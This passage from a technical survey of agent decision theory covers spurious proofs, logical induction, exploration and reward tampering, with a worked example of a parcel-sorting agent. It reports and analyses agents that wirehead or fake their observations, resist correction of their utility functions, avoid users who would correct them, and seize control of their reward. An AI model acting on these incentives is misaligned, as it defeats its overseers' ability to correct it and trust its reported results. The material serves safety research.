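| LSED^R | does not believe that it fails to know P | no |
| LSED^S | does not know that it fails to know P | no |

Ahrenbach doesn't apply these logics to the five-and-ten problem, but they would block the Löb argument there. Let P again be the sentence "A()=5 → U()=5, and A()=10 → U()=0", and suppose the agent acts on what it believes instead of on PA proofs. If it believes P, it takes the 5, which makes P true, so the premise of Löb's theorem still holds. But the proof of the theorem fails at line 6, □S → □□S (positive introspection). Ahrenbach gives a small model in which an agent believes "if I believe P, then P" without believing P. The argument for the 5 therefore fails, and with no other reason to believe the 5 is better, the agent falls back on the 10.

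When such an agent believes something, it can no longer infer that it believes it. This also rules out useful arguments, such as the one from Löb's theorem that leads two FairBots to cooperate. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with the new logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They could still do so without the theorem. Levine describes CliqueBot, which cooperates exactly when its opponent's source code is byte-for-byte identical to its own, so a single extra space in the opponent's code would make it defect.

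A program that searches for PA proofs can't adopt this repair, because the third condition holds for PA and the programmer can't change that. To use the repair, the agent would have to get its beliefs from something other than the theorems of a theory like PA.

The knowledge part of both logics also has a problem that giving up axiom 4 doesn't fix. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know S", which Ahrenbach's agents are supposed to be able to consider. If the agent knew S, then S would be true, so the agent wouldn't know S. So the agent doesn't know S. That is equivalent to S, so the logic has proved S. But the agent knows every theorem, so it knows S, which is a contradiction. This argument uses the first condition and the principle that knowledge is true, but not positive introspection. It doesn't apply to the belief operator on its own, because beliefs can be false.

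### Estimates in place of proofs

An agent might instead learn from experience what each action yields. To do so, it needs a way to be uncertain about facts that its source code already determines. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat the probability of a mathematical sentence as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. A slow process releases new theorems every day, and traders buy and sell shares. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices from which no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Its prices often settle on sensible values long before a proof is available. For example, it learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that some very late digit of π is a 7, if nobody can predict that digit efficiently. It also learns accurate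 beliefs about its own current probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues caution that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run.

The obvious way to build an agent from a logical inductor is to have it estimate what it will get if it takes each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that if this agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day, it may take the 5 rather than the 10 every time.

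Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and spends it on conditional contracts, which are void unless the agent takes a particular bill. These contracts push the estimate for the 5 to 5 and the estimate for the 10 below that, say to 0, so the agent takes the 5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about the 5 were accurate and its bets about the 10 are void. It still has all its money the next day and can do the same again.

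Other traders may be sure that the 10 pays 10, but they can't profit from it because their bets about the 10 are void too, so the false estimate doesn't break the rule against exploitation. The agent's own choice keeps the estimate from being tested, as it does with a spurious proof, but here nobody has proved the false claim.

One commenter suggested making the market give each action at least some small probability. Another replied that the trader still wouldn't lose money unless the agent sometimes actually took the 10. A third noted that the inductor could solve this problem if it respected propositional logic and gave probability 1 to whatever had been proved, since the payoffs have short proofs. But Garrabrant's example represents harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its actions pay and has to generalize from past cases.

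### Taking actions at random

Epsilon-exploration makes the agent take the 10 sometimes, because the agent takes each action with a small probability ε, whatever its estimates are. The rich trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the 10 while exploring and receives 10. Garrabrant reports that an agent that explores pseudorandomly learns to take the 10, except in a fraction of rounds no larger than about ε.

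The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing about ordinary rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent explore by having it take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

An agent that makes many decisions will also explore harmful actions, including some it can't undo, such as shutting itself off. Garrabrant considered an agent that almost never explores but learns from simulated worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. This works only if the environment doesn't also respond to what happens in those other worlds.

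Even when exploration is safe, it may mislead the agent, because a random action can have different results from a policy of taking that action. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer wants someone with too much integrity to steal, even if they could get away with it, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. A theft that happens by random exploration may go well for the agent, since the interviewer may be unable to predict it or may not think a single lapse worth punishing. The agent's data then indicate that stealing is worthwhile. But if the agent stole as a matter of course, the interviewer would see this and trust it much less.

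Garrabrant gives a formal version based on Newcomb's problem. The agent gets a reward for taking the 10 and a much larger one for being predicted to take the 5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent. When the agent explores, its choice can't affect the prediction, because neither the agent nor the predictor knew that it was about to explore. The 10 therefore looks better in every exploratory round, so the agent learns to take it almost always and misses the larger reward. For the same reason, the agent learns to defect against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

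A commenter on *Decision Theory* hoped to avoid the risks by making the exploration probability infinitesimal, so that exploration never happens. Garrabrant replied that an agent with private random bits that change nothing else in the world effectively has a causal counterfactual. Like CounterfactuallyDoing, it evaluates an action by what would follow if an outside intervention changed only its action, so the same problems with twins and predictors return.

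The second obstacle in Garrabrant's title remains even if the predictor is powerful enough to foresee exploration. Suppose the agent learns a bit that the predictor can't see. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. Once the agent sees a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done after a 0, and if it sees a 0, it has nothing to gain from the prediction. So it takes the 10 in both cases and never gets the large reward. Before seeing the bit, it would have wanted to commit to taking the 5 after a 0.

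Updateless decision theory handles this by choosing a whole policy from the agent's original probabilities. Nobody knew how to do the same with a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from a fixed starting point the agent can return to. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. People sometimes accept a small disadvantage to behave the same way whether or not they have something to hide, as poker players do.

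### Testing whatever promises more

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, answer the first obstacle without random exploration. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. In each round it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must satisfy two requirements:

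1. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed the rewards it actually gets, on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

One hypothesis recommends taking the 10 and predicts a reward of 10. An agent that settled on the 5 with an estimate of 5 would have to test this hypothesis, because it predicts a higher reward than the agent expects. Every test yields the predicted 10, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After that, its estimate is at least 10, and by the first requirement its average reward must approach 10, so it must take the 10 in nearly every round. The rich trader, by contrast, could maintain its false estimate because nobody had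 to take the 10.

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays the amount it promised, and collects the reward. A hypothesis that makes false promises runs out of money, but it receives a small allowance so it can bid again later.

The theory assigns rewards only to options that the agent takes, so it doesn't need to define what rewards the others would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a recognizable option gives at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least that level. The agent therefore learns to take only the second box in Newcomb's problem. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the theory also permits worse outcomes.

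These guarantees concern only long-run averages. An agent can satisfy both requirements and still take the 5 in its first million rounds, and the theory doesn't cover one-time decisions. Testing is also risky in the same way as random exploration. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for an action that would shut the agent off, the agent has to try that action.

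## When an agent has reason to alter its reward signal

The repairs so far change how an agent works out the results of each action, but they don't specify which results are good. An agent with correct beliefs about all its actions can still press its own reward button, whether it plans with proofs or with probabilities. For example, the parcel sorter has a reason to press the supervisor's button if it compares plans by the count it expects, but not if it compares them by the number of parcels it expects to sort.

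### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines which of four kinds of agent would use complete control over their own inputs if they had it. The agents are closely related to AIXI. Each considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights these by prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Ring and Orseau's world consists of an inner environment that responds to the agent's actions and a delusion box between that environment and the agent. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The program turns the real observation into the one the agent receives. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to think it likely that the box exists.

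| agent | what gives it utility | what it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement-learning | the reward, from 0 to 1, that comes with each observation | has it report a reward of 1 at every step |
| goal-seeking | observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | has it produce the shortest such sequence |
| prediction-seeking | each observation that it predicts correctly | has it produce a predictable sequence |
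| knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many possible environments as it can | does not use it consistently |

For the reinforcement learner, let p be the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes the agent gets the full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may use it at lower values of p. This threshold is about 67 percent when r is 0.5 and about 91 percent when r is 0.9.

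The goal-seeking agent needs much less certainty, because its utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose the real goal takes 10 steps and a fake sequence of observations takes 3. The fake is then worth 128 times as much, so the agent uses the box if it gives the box a probability above 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it can predict a constant stream of inputs without error, which it can't do in a complicated environment. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box. The agent's own program determines the box's output, so that output can't help the agent rule out theories about the inner environment.

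The reinforcement learner can still see the world after tampering because it replaces only its reward, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and so blind themselves. This difference matters in Ring and Orseau's second model, where the environment can overwrite the agent's code. With a constant reward of 1 from the box, the reinforcement learner can lose utility only by losing its code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only alternative to the agent's program always takes the same action and has the box output 0. They argue that the best reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. So an agent that has tampered with its reward may keep acting in the world to protect its code.

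Ring and Orseau offer these results as "statements" with "arguments", a weaker standard than theorems and proofs. The statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it behaves as its designers intended. But it resists the box because the box can't fake the knowledge it seeks, and few practical tasks have goals that can't be faked. A parcel sorter built this way would study the parcels and the supervisor, and would sort parcels only when it learned something from sorting them.

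### Scoring plans with the present utility function

Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of agent in 2011, the observation-utility maximiser. Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The two designs compare plans as follows:

- A reinforcement learner maximises the expected sum of the rewards that h will contain.
- An observation-utility maximiser maximises the expected value of U(h), where U is a utility function that it already has.

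Suppose the parcel sorter's reward comes from a small module that reads the counter and outputs a number, and the arm can swap this module for one that always outputs a million. Both agents predict that the swap would lead to a stream of millions and no more sorted parcels. The reinforcement learner adds up the millions and makes the swap. The observation-utility maximiser evaluates that future with the function in the present module, ignoring the new module's output, and gives it a low score because it contains few sorted parcels.

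Demski compares the difference between the two agents to the difference between mentioning a word and using it. The reinforcement learner maximises "the function in the module", whatever that turns out to be, while Dewey's agent maximises the function that is in the module now. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading because changing the design removes the reason to tamper. Designers who keep the reinforcement learner have to punish tampering or make the agent falsely believe that tampering is impossible, and its reason to tamper remains.

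Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also has a fixed utility function, so it would gain nothing from altering a reward. It still uses the delusion box, because its utility function depends only on observations, which the box can fake. Dewey's utility function, U, also depends on the agent's actions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider this the main advantage of utility functions over rewards, since U can give a low score to any history in which the agent faked its observations. To write such a U, the designer has to know which actions produce fake observations.

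### When the agent can rewrite its utility function

The 2016 paper is mainly about an agent that can change U itself. In its model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the agent's utility function for the next step. In a parallel model, the agent instead chooses its next policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the utility of each later step by a further discount factor γ, which is less than 1.

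Everitt and colleagues define three agents by how they value an action. Let u_t be the agent's present utility function, u_t+1 the one it will have next, π its present policy, and h′ the history after the action and the world's response. E stands for the expected value, and V for the value of everything that follows:

```
hedonistic:   E[ u_t+1(h′) + γ V(h′),  if π goes on choosing ]
ignorant:     E[ u_t(h′)   + γ V(h′),  if π goes on choosing ]
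realistic:    E[ u_t(h′)   + γ V(h′),  if the new policy chooses ]
```

The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the function it will have then. The other two agents judge the whole future by their present function. Of those two, only the realistic agent accounts for how changing itself will affect its later actions.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The three agents treat this command differently:

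1. The hedonistic agent submits it. Every later step then has utility 1, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99. No way of playing chess can beat that, because it is the highest total possible.
2. The ignorant agent is indifferent. It expects its present policy to go on choosing good moves, so the command seems to change nothing. It may submit the command by accident, and it may damage its own circuits for the same reason.
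3. The realistic agent doesn't submit it. It predicts that its later self would be satisfied with any move and would lose, which is a bad result by its present function.

For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimally by the original utility function. They admit it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by that standard, since they maximise that function. Bill Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, which is also true of the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. It assumes the agent knows what its modifications do, and covers only situations the agent actually reaches.

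The realistic agent protects its utility function even when the designers made a mistake in it, so it resists correction. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about its task, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also remove its own random exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

The theorem also does not rule out the delusion box. A realistic chess player keeps its utility function, but it may still alter the chessboard program to report wins.

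### Tampering with the function and tampering with its input

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "implemented reward function" for the program that turns information about the world into a reward. An agent can tamper with that function or with the information that reaches it. The parcel sorter tampers with the function if it rewires its counter to add ten for every press, and with the information if its arm presses the button. Corrupting the feedback that people use to train or update the function also counts as tampering with the function.

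The analysis uses diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a reason to cause an event only if a path of arrows runs from its action through the event to something it maximises. A path makes a reason possible but doesn't guarantee one. For example, if the reward function already gives every state the highest reward, the agent gains nothing by changing it.

A small grid world illustrates tampering with the reward function. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its designers want only diamonds there. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for rocks and for diamonds. The numbers start out wrong and reward rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both. The agent can also flip either number by stepping on a particular square. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

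Current-reward-function optimisation changes what the agent adds up. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, Θ_t the settings of the reward function at that time, and k the time at which the agent decides:

- An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times t.
- A current-reward-function agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over the same times.

Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested this in 2007 for his Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite its own code. Future settings don't appear in the second sum, so the agent can't raise its score by flipping the numbers.

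The agent may still care about future settings indirectly, because they will determine what it does later. An agent that takes this into account when planning corresponds to the realistic agent of 2016. In the grid world it leaves the numbers alone but avoids the user, because after a correction it would stop collecting the rocks it now values. An agent that plans as if its present settings would govern all its later actions corresponds to the ignorant agent. It neither flips the numbers nor avoids the user. This indifference seemed dangerous in 2016 because such an agent might damage itself, but it is useful here because it lets people correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents is more important than letting the user change it.

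One assumption behind these results is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent may have reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate, as a player might in a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code. Even when the assumptions hold, the indifferent agent doesn't prepare for corrections, so it may put itself in a position where it can't achieve its next goal.

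A third design treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the grid world, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it has reason to trust them. Its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This is mostly what designers want, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could also get more information by forcefully interrogating the user.

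None of these changes prevents tampering with the input. In another version of the grid world, the agent and its reward function see only four nearby squares. The agent can visit a particular square to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its view with four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. Using the current reward function doesn't help, because the agent hasn't changed that function and the fake diamonds satisfy it.

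In principle, a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history can solve this. It could give reward only for one exact sequence of moves that brings the diamond to the goal area. But anyone who knew that sequence could program the agent to follow it directly.

Hibbard suggested computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. The agent's first observations are accurate, and it can clear its view again later, so an agent that predicts its future observations well has reason to remember where the real diamonds are. A reward function based on those beliefs needn't reward fake ones. The agent might then gain by altering the model that forms its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive in the same way as before, by having the agent judge its plans with its current model and plan as if that model would stay in use.

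This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, and those beliefs may be the internal state of a neural network. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the agent has completed its task, because otherwise its beliefs can't contain that information.

### Pointing a goal at the world

All these designs need a function that scores the future correctly. Demski's hard problem of wireheading is what to do when nobody can write one. If the goal is to satisfy a person, for instance, the agent can observe the person's words, ratings and button presses, but these are only signs of satisfaction. An agent that maximises the signs may manipulate the person into being easy to satisfy. The delusion box also has a hard version, because an agent would know that the box's output isn't real if it had a perfect model of the world, but no designer can supply one.

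Dewey's proposal for an unknown utility function was to average over the candidates. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ P(U | h) U(h),

where the sum covers all candidate functions U, and P(U | h) is how probable each one is given the history. This requires a rule for how strongly each observation supports each candidate. As Everitt and colleagues explain, the agent can't learn the rule from its data, because it never observes the intended reward. The designer has to supply it. One proposal is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally to get the intended task done. But feedback that the agent has corrupted needn't fit that assumption, so the agent would misread it.

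Demski also describes a case where the agent's reasoning about itself brings the problem back. Suppose an AI system's goal is to do whatever an ideal human society would decide on after long deliberation. The system can't run such a society, so it has to work out what the society would decide. Suppose also that the society would run a copy of the system to understand the decisions it faces. The copy makes the same choices as the system, so the system's choice affects what it concludes about its own goal. If the copy could take over the deliberation, the system could make the society settle on values that are easy to satisfy.

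Demski proposes that the system ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its own utility function. He notes that this resembles causal decision theory. The altered copies in the twin version of the five-and-ten problem also ignored such a link, which cost the agent money.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent can't determine from evidence alone whether its goal is the state of the world that people reward or the sending of the reward itself. The agent in the paper infers its goal from its observations, rather than having reward as its goal by definition. Suppose people send it a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them, and leave it to find out what that something is. It may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because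 a reward was sent every time the agent received one. The agent then has a reason to take control of the sending.

The two hypotheses for the parcel sorter are that its goal is sorted parcels and that its goal is a high count. They fit the evidence equally well as long as only the supervisor presses the button. If the arm presses it once, the count rises without a parcel being sorted, which is evidence for the second hypothesis and against the first. The supervisor can't provide evidence that favors the first hypothesis over the second, because anything the supervisor tells the machine has to reach it as a signal.

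Cohen and colleagues' argument relies on a few assumptions about an advanced agent that learns its goal and plans in an unknown environment. The parcel sorter shows why some are necessary. The machine has to consider the second hypothesis, must not start with a near-zero probability for it, and has to be able to reach the button without too much difficulty. Suppose sorting earns 60 points an hour under either hypothesis, while pressing the button earns 1,000 under the second and nothing under the first. Pressing is then the better plan if the second hypothesis is more than 6 percent likely. A designer could block the argument by building in a strong enough preference for the first hypothesis, but would then face the same hard problem of formally describing "sorted parcels".

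Cohen and colleagues give their main concern with each of five ways to avoid the problem: making the agent short-sighted, having it imitate people, having it pick at random from the better actions instead of taking the best one (quantilization), making it averse to risk, and having it infer goals from human behaviour. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the same work also concludes that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. That conclusion depends on how capable the agent is, but the ambiguity about its goal does not.

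### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Everitt and colleagues use "reinforcement-learning agent" to mean any agent that optimises a reward signal, so their claims don't establish whether reinforcement learning, as engineers practise it, produces such agents.

Critics of this literature argue that an agent often has no reason to alter its reward signal. During training, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a network, making whatever led to the reward more likely to happen again. The network needn't represent the reward at all. A machine rewarded for sorting parcels may come to aim at sorted parcels, in which case it would have no reason to press the reward button if it later found out about it.

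*Reward Function Design*, a forum post, describes a common type of system in which the agent rates its plans with a learned value function rather than the true reward function. Training makes the two agree in familiar situations, but they can differ in new ones. Reaching for the button for the first time is a new situation, so the value function may rate it too low or too high.

Demski agrees that training an agent with rewards doesn't by definition make it pursue reward, but he argues that training can't correct some mistaken aims. If two networks are equally capable, and one aims at sorted parcels while the other aims at the count, the second earns at least as much reward in every situation, and more whenever the two aims conflict. So no reward or penalty can teach a network that the count was the wrong aim.

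One critic answered that the order of events matters. If a network comes to value sorted parcels before it knows anything about its training, the aim of raising the count may never get enough reinforcement to grow. Demski doubted this, though with low confidence. He thinks large networks contain all the competing hypotheses in some form from the start, so the order of the evidence makes little difference, and he expects this to be truer of language models than of reinforcement learners. The critic replied with the extreme case of an agent that values diamonds, finds out about its training, and sets its own learning rate to zero, so that no later reward could change what it values. The case proves that order can matter, but it is little evidence of how often it does in ordinary training.

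### Two experiments

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when a language model's own grades set its reward. They first proved a result about agents that can tamper with their reward to always get the maximum of 1, as a model can by giving itself full marks. If no honest action yields more than some lower amount r on average, tampering is better than any honest action by at least 1 − r, in every situation and however much the agent cares about the future.

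The experiments used two models of modest size, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and trained them on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions. In the first, the reward came from an outside check of the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

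Llama's reward on the summaries rose to about 0.95 when its grade was the reward, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When the reward came from outside checking, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. Both conditions used the same grading prompt, so the difference of 0.37 comes from the link to the reward, and the other 0.55 is ordinary overconfidence. Inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so tampering didn't always replace doing the task.

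This bears on only part of the dispute about trained agents. The training algorithm makes an output more likely whenever it earns more than the recent average, so training can push grades upward even if the model has no idea of reward and no plan to get it. The experiment confirms that training reinforces tampering once a model happens to do it, but doesn't show whether a model that had learned an honest aim would look for a way to tamper. Africa and Ting also caution that they tested only small models and a very simple form of tampering.

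*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether tampering does less harm when the signal can give only a limited total reward. Its agents have needs, somewhat like hunger. In a small grid world, an agent gets the task reward by picking up a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. It also needs to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door, and these three needs grow over time. Each need starts at 0.5, and the agent's total drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 0.75. The agent gets a reward whenever the drive falls and a penalty whenever it rises. Over an episode, these add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no agent can collect more than 0.75 from its needs.

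Some of the agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. In the terms of the 2021 paper, this is tampering with the input, because it changes the needs that serve as the reward function's input, not the function itself. Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm, in four settings with 20 runs each, and counted a run as solving the task if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes at the end of training. Without the reset action, 71 of the 80 runs solved the task, compared with only 2 when the action was available. In a second task, which also involved a key and a locked door, all 20 runs solved the task without the action and none of the 20 did with it.

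These agents had no good reason to abandon the task. A failed episode earns at most 0.75 in total, but on each of 200 layouts that Metoyer checked afterwards, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and then reaching the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7. Their behaviour was close to random, and in two of the four settings they pressed the reset less often than a random agent would. Metoyer therefore prefers to describe the result as PPO failing to learn the task rather than learning to tamper.

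This is probably partly because an agent whose needs are near zero gets almost no relief from picking up the key or opening the door, so it loses the rewards that would have guided it. But that can't be the full explanation, because in one setting the agent solved the task in 11 of 20 runs when it had no needs, and in 1 of 20 when it had needs it could reset.

Theories of when an agent has reason to tamper describe the best plan available to it, and in this experiment the best plan included solving the task. Training rarely found that plan without a large enough penalty for tampering. In the same setting, Metoyer subtracted a small amount from the reward each time the agent reset its needs. A penalty of 0.01 raised the number of solved runs only from 1 to 3 out of 20, but with a penalty of 0.1 all 20 solved the task, though Metoyer had predicted that the agents would still fail. In 7 of those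 20 runs, the agent still reset its needs at least once per episode on average, as well as reaching the goal.

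## Whether a proof-based agent tampers: a worked example

Participants in early discussions of updateless decision theory disagreed about whether it prevents reward tampering. Some said it solves the problem completely, because the agent's utility can depend on the state of the world instead of on what the agent experiences. Others thought it made no difference and asked to see the mathematics.

There appears to be no published example of a proof-based agent choosing between doing its task and tampering. The example below is new but combines existing ideas: the five-and-ten program of Demski and Garrabrant, the chicken rule, the troll from the troll bridge, and published definitions of tampering. The derivations adapt published arguments to new payoffs.

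### Two actions and two goals

The parcel sorter has one shift and two possible actions. If it works (W), it sorts five parcels, the supervisor presses the button five times, and the counter reads 5. If it tampers (T), it sorts one parcel, the supervisor presses the button once, and then the sorter's arm presses it nine more times.

| | parcels sorted (V) | counter reading (R) |
|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 5 |
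| T | 1 | 10 |

Africa and Ting use "wireheading" only for manipulating the measurement process. They distinguish it from exploiting a measure that works as designed but captures the objective poorly, as a machine would if it sorted only the lightest parcels to get more presses. T is wireheading in their sense, and Everitt and colleagues would class it as tampering with the reward function's input.

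The agent's goal is whichever of these programs serves as its U():

```
V():
    if A() = W: return 5
    if A() = T: return 1

R():
    if A() = W: return 5
    if A() = T: return 10
```

The two agents are the V-agent and the R-agent. Each has the full source code of its U(), so neither lacks information about what tampering does.

### Without a repair, the goal makes no difference

The programmer names one action, n, which the agent takes only if it can prove that n is better. The other action, d, is the default.

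```
A():
    search for proofs of sentences of the form
        (A()=n → U()=x) and (A()=d → U()=y),  with x > y
    if the search finds one: return n
    otherwise: return d
```

Here x and y can be 0, 1, 5 or 10, and the search again covers every proof, however long.

Let u be the actual value of U() when A() returns n, and let P be "A()=n → U()=u, and A()=d → U()=0". As in the five-and-ten problem, a proof of P would make the agent return n, which would make P true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P, and the agent returns n. The argument requires u to be above 0, but it doesn't depend on the actual value of U() when A() returns d, so it holds for both goals and for either choice of n.

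If T is the named action, the V-agent proves "A()=T → V()=1, and A()=W → V()=0", so it tampers and sorts one parcel when it could have sorted five. It has nothing to gain from pressing the button, because the counter isn't part of its goal. If W is the named action, the R-agent proves "A()=W → R()=5, and A()=T → R()=0", so it works and gets a reading of 5 when it could have had 10. In the other two cases, the named action is also the better one, and there is a sensible proof as well as the spurious one.

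Making work the default and requiring a proof for anything else, as a designer worried about tampering might do, causes both versions of this agent to tamper. Both versions work if tampering is the default and work requires a proof, even though that design looks reckless.

Nobody can learn the agent's goal by watching it, because an R-agent that works every shift behaves just like a V-agent. Demski and Garrabrant mention the "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for a system that behaves as intended during training while planning to take control later. This R-agent has no such plan, but it would start tampering if someone corrected the fault in its reasoning.

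As in the five-and-ten problem, a larger proof budget can make the agent do worse at its own goal. The V-agent that needs a proof to tamper switches from working to tampering, and the R-agent that needs a proof to work switches from tampering to working.

Agents that treat both actions in the same way can also fail, not just the lopsided program, which treats one action as a default. Benson-Tilsen studied such agents, which record the first provable utility on each action's list of candidates. He proved that, with two actions, the agent takes the worse one exactly when the first candidate for the better action ranks below both the first candidate for the worse action and the worse action's real payoff. The agent's tie-break rule decides which of two equal numbers ranks higher.

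Suppose the programmer lists the candidates in ascending order for both actions, so both lists start with 0, and the agent breaks ties in favor of T. If PA proved A() ≠ W, the agent would record 0 for W and at least 0 for T, so it would take T. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves A() ≠ W. The V-agent tampers because of the tie-break rule, even though its real payoffs, 5 and 1, aren't tied. If the agent instead breaks ties in favor of W, then by the same argument, both agents work.

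A programmer could also name an action by accident, by using a searcher that starts with the actions likely to have shorter proofs, like the searcher in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The result of nine button presses is probably easier to predict than that of a shift spent handling parcels of different shapes, so such a searcher could use its whole search budget on tampering first and find the spurious proof.

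### With the chicken rule, the action follows the goal

Now put two checks in front of the agent's search, and give the agent a halting oracle to carry them out:

```
    if PA proves A() ≠ T: return T
    if PA proves A() ≠ W: return W
```

If PA is sound, neither check returns anything, and PA never proves two different utilities for the same action. The code of U() supplies a proof of each real payoff, so those are the only utilities that PA proves. This settles what each agent does:

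1. For the V-agent, PA proves 5 for W and 1 for T. If W is the named action, the search finds a proof that it is better, and the agent works. If T is the named action, no proof favours it, and the agent falls back on W.
2. For the R-agent, PA proves 10 for T and 5 for W. If T is the named action, the agent finds the proof and tampers. If W is the named action, the agent finds no proof for it and falls back on T.

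The V-agent works and the R-agent tampers, whichever action the programmer named. By the same reasoning, whenever the payoff depends only on the action and PA can prove each action's payoff, an agent takes the action that has the higher utility by its own utility function.

The chicken rule therefore prevents tampering only if the designers gave the agent the right goal. If a spurious proof was keeping an R-agent at work, adding the chicken rule makes the agent tamper. In the old dispute about updateless decision theory, the optimists were right about the V-agent, provided that it has a chicken rule and that someone can write V().

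### A guard that never acts

If the designers can't write V(), they may have to keep the R-agent and try to deter it. Demski and Garrabrant consider a reward box that defends itself by punishing attempts to modify it. They object that an agent that understands the situation will still be motivated to take control of the box. The troll bridge suggests a stranger deterrent, a guard on the counter whose condition for punishing is never met:

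```
R():
    if A() = T and PA is inconsistent: return 0
    if A() = T: return 10
    otherwise: return 5
```

If PA is sound, the first line never applies, and a program that simply tampered would get a reading of 10. For the R-agent with the chicken rule, the troll bridge derivation carries over, with tampering in place of crossing. Let C be the sentence A()=T → R()=0, and assume □C. PA then proves that T yields 0 and, from the code of R(), that W yields 5. If PA refutes neither action, those are the only utilities it proves, and the agent chooses W, whichever action the programmer named. So the agent tampers only if the chicken rule makes it, which requires a proof of A() ≠ T. PA could then also prove A()=T, so it would be inconsistent, and the guard would set the reading to 0. PA therefore proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

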